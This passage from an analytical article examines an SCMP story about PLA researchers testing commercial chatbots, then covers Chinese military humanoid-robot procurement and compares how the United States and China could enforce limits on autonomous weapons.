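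Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* compares the story with the Chinese paper line by line. Pekingnology is a Beijing-based newsletter whose founder used to work for the state news agency Xinhua, so it is not a neutral source. But the article quotes the Chinese passages in full and translates them, so readers can check its main claims.

Sun Yifeng and his colleagues published the paper in December 2023 in *Command Control & Simulation*, the journal of a state-owned shipbuilder's research institute. They proposed a "situation awareness agent", a program that would predict how a battle might develop. It would have separate components for memory, planning, carrying out plans and evaluating them. They called their work a preliminary idea and attempt. The passages that Pekingnology quotes do not describe a finished military AI that could have communicated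 with Ernie.

The experiments consisted of three prompts. The researchers gave Ernie a list of American and Libyan forces and asked how the Americans would attack. They then asked how Libya should respond, and Ernie's recommendations included concentrating air defences around cities such as Tripoli and Benghazi. Finally, they gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War and asked where several units would go next.

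The South China Morning Post wrote that the Libyan scenario simulated an American invasion in 2011, and that the models correctly predicted the next American move. But the scenario listed F-111F bombers, which the United States had retired in the 1990s, and it matches the American air raids of 1986. Ernie's training data may have included accounts of those raids, so a correct answer could have come from memory. The researchers found Ernie's answers too general to help predict a battle.

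The newspaper's phrase about human involvement comes from the Chinese word for "fully automatic" (全自动). Pekingnology calls the phrase a mistranslation and suggests "of its own volition", which is hardly better. The newspaper understood the word well enough but mistook the researchers' goal for something they had already achieved. The paper's introduction also says the agent would generate possible developments "for human final decision-making".

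The first version of the story claimed that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its AI and the commercial models. The South China Morning Post later changed this to "tested". According to Pekingnology, it did not mark the change until Monday evening, after the market had closed.

The paper therefore shows that PLA researchers tried commercial chatbots in 2023 and hoped to build a planning tool with such models. It does not show that they had connected a military AI to a commercial one, that a machine worked without people, or that Baidu cooperated. This experiment was trivial, but the PLA's interest in software agents for wargames was real. Even Pekingnology's rebuttal lists earlier papers on them by the same researchers.

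The *Terminator* warning is even weaker evidence of PLA opinion. It came from an anonymous scientist, and it is unknown whether he had any connection with the PLA. He was worried about models with unrestricted access to military networks. That fear may be reasonable, but Sun's team had typed questions into a chatbot, so their experiment does not support it.

The South China Morning Post is also the source of many other English-language reports on Chinese military AI, including those about the battlefield 5G station and the swarm that should "find and kill them all". The mistakes of January 2024 are a good reason to check those stories against the Chinese originals, though they do not make the stories false. The developers' abstract for the swarm algorithm reports a more modest result than the headlines.

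### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchases can show what an army is willing to pay for, regardless of what its authors write. Reuters reviewed more than 100 documents on military humanoid robots in China, including procurement notices, academic studies, patents and company materials. It concluded in September 2026 that China's defence establishment was speeding up its research and planning to use the robots in a future war.

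The known purchases are small. In May 2025 the PLA invited bids for one humanoid robot, including installation and training. A notice issued four months later, with an NUDT email address, was for a system to help a humanoid perceive its surroundings and handle objects. In June 2026 the PLA set aside about $300,000 for a system to record and label data from a humanoid's cameras, radar and motion sensors. Reuters could not find out whether suppliers had filled the first two orders. The documents show a research programme, which is far short of an army of humanoids.

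The research does have a military purpose. In June 2025 NUDT held a competition in which robots had to enter an area behind enemy lines, map it and find targets. In August 2025, a month after *PLA Daily* printed its warning about indiscriminate killing by humanoids, NUDT researchers published a model of an urban assault in which six robots join two teams of soldiers and clear a building room by room. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or small vehicles. The researchers expected the equipment to be available within five to ten years. They did not say which weapons the robots would carry, when they could fire or what they should do if they met civilians.

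*PLA Daily* sounded more impatient 13 months after it published its warning. On 28 August 2026, two days after a humanoid sports event in Beijing, it called for researchers to turn laboratory robots into "combatants" who can win battles, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper. But different contributors write for *PLA Daily*, so this does not prove that anyone had changed their mind. Wang Yonghua of the Academy of Military Science expressed both attitudes in one commentary in November 2025, writing that humanoids still had "a longer way to go" in military use, but would stream onto the battlefield if the technology improved and became cheap enough.

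A better test is whether the PLA pays for the safeguards its authors recommend. Terrain data will help a robot walk through a ruined house, but it won't help the robot recognise a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting. Norinco, the state-owned arms maker, offers a remote-control system for its Fuxi humanoid robot that would keep a person in charge as long as the radio link works. Reuters mentions no order for software that recognises surrender or for tests of a stop command, but the notices contain few details, and the PLA could be doing such work in its own laboratories.

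Humanoids are also only a small part of China's work on autonomous weapons. The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping called them a "gimmick" in Lianhe Zaobao's *为满足未来战场需求* (2026), because drones already do the work of robots in Ukraine. A Taiwanese analyst in the same article estimated that a humanoid's battery might last only an hour or two in combat. The swarm demonstrations by NUDT and CETC are more relevant than humanoids to whether the PLA is building weapons that its commanders may be unable to recall.

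### Why an army builds what it fears

People in the PLA have different opinions and priorities. They can include a lawyer who worries about civilian deaths, an engineer working on a robot that can climb stairs, and a general who must plan for a war over Taiwan. Their articles may contradict each other even when every writer is sincere.

One officer can also hold both views. If he thinks a weapon is unreliable, he may conclude that the PLA needs to do more research before using it, and that research makes the PLA more likely to get the weapon. He may also fear an American swarm more than a Chinese one that gets out of control, particularly if he believes the Americans are ahead. The experts in the CSET survey made similar arguments.

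Each country can find evidence that the other is ahead, which gives people in both a reason to ask for more money. Reuters reports that Chinese companies made about 95 percent of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025 and that the American industry trails far behind. Wu nevertheless says the US Army leads in military humanoids. He writes that two American Phantom MK-1 robots went to Ukraine in February 2026 for reconnaissance, and that their manufacturer plans to build 50,000 by the end of 2027, though that number is only the company's goal. Both accounts could be true, because Reuters is describing industry and Wu is describing armies.

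The United States also writes about the dangers of autonomous weapons while buying them. The Pentagon has a directive meant to prevent unintended attacks, but it is buying swarms and preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. In 2025 the US Army launched a competition for humanoid robots that might scout, clear obstacles and take part in urban attacks, with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. A Chinese analyst would need to read both the directive and the contracts to judge how careful the Americans are.

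China and the United States both warn about such weapons while buying them, so the purchases no more prove that Chinese warnings are dishonest than that American ones are. It would be more useful to know whether officials in either country have ever delayed, changed or cancelled a weapon because they could not control it, but neither army publishes much about such decisions.

### Who can enforce a promise

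A stated limit means more if someone other than the commander can check it and object. Without that check, an army could secretly remove the stop command from a swarm because the enemy has learned to forge it.

In the United States, senior officials would probably have to approve the change under Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon waived that review, it would have to tell the congressional defence committees. Members of Congress could question officials in private and refuse to fund the swarm. The Pentagon also has an inspector general and an office that tests weapons independently of their developers. A journalist might learn of the change from an insider, and a supplier could object in public, as Anthropic did.

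These checks are weaker in practice than on paper. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, and Hegseth cut the testing office's staff by about half that May. Members of Congress may not be free to reveal what they learn in secret briefings. Courts usually leave military decisions to the president, and the Anthropic rulings concerned the treatment of a supplier, not the safety of a weapon. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive.

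In China, the check would have to come from inside the Party and the army. Political commissars, military auditors and the Central Military Commission's discipline inspectors can investigate an officer who breaks a rule, and Xi's purges show how severe the consequences can be. The risk of punishment could keep a general from removing the stop command without permission, but it would not restrain the commission if the commission itself ordered the removal, because the inspectors answer to the commission and Xi chairs it.

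Nobody outside this chain has comparable power. The National People's Congress approves the defence budget but does not publicly debate individual weapons. Chinese administrative courts cannot hear cases against acts of state in national defence, and censors can stop a newspaper from reporting a breach. Companies have little room to refuse the army, since the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. In 2024 Baidu publicly denied having a partnership with the PLA, but did not say it would reject one.

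Foreign investors punished Baidu for its supposed connection to the PLA, so a company listed in Hong Kong has a financial reason to avoid working with the PLA, or at least to keep any cooperation quiet. State-owned groups such as CETC and Norinco, which build the weapons, do not face that pressure in the same way.

The Chinese system can therefore enforce a limit very strictly for as long as the leadership wants it. American limits depend less on one person, but secrecy and political loyalty can weaken them too. If either army removed the stop command, the public might not hear of it before the swarm was used. In the United States, a leak, lawsuit or congressional hearing could still reveal the change later, but the Chinese public would probably learn of it only if the Party announced it.
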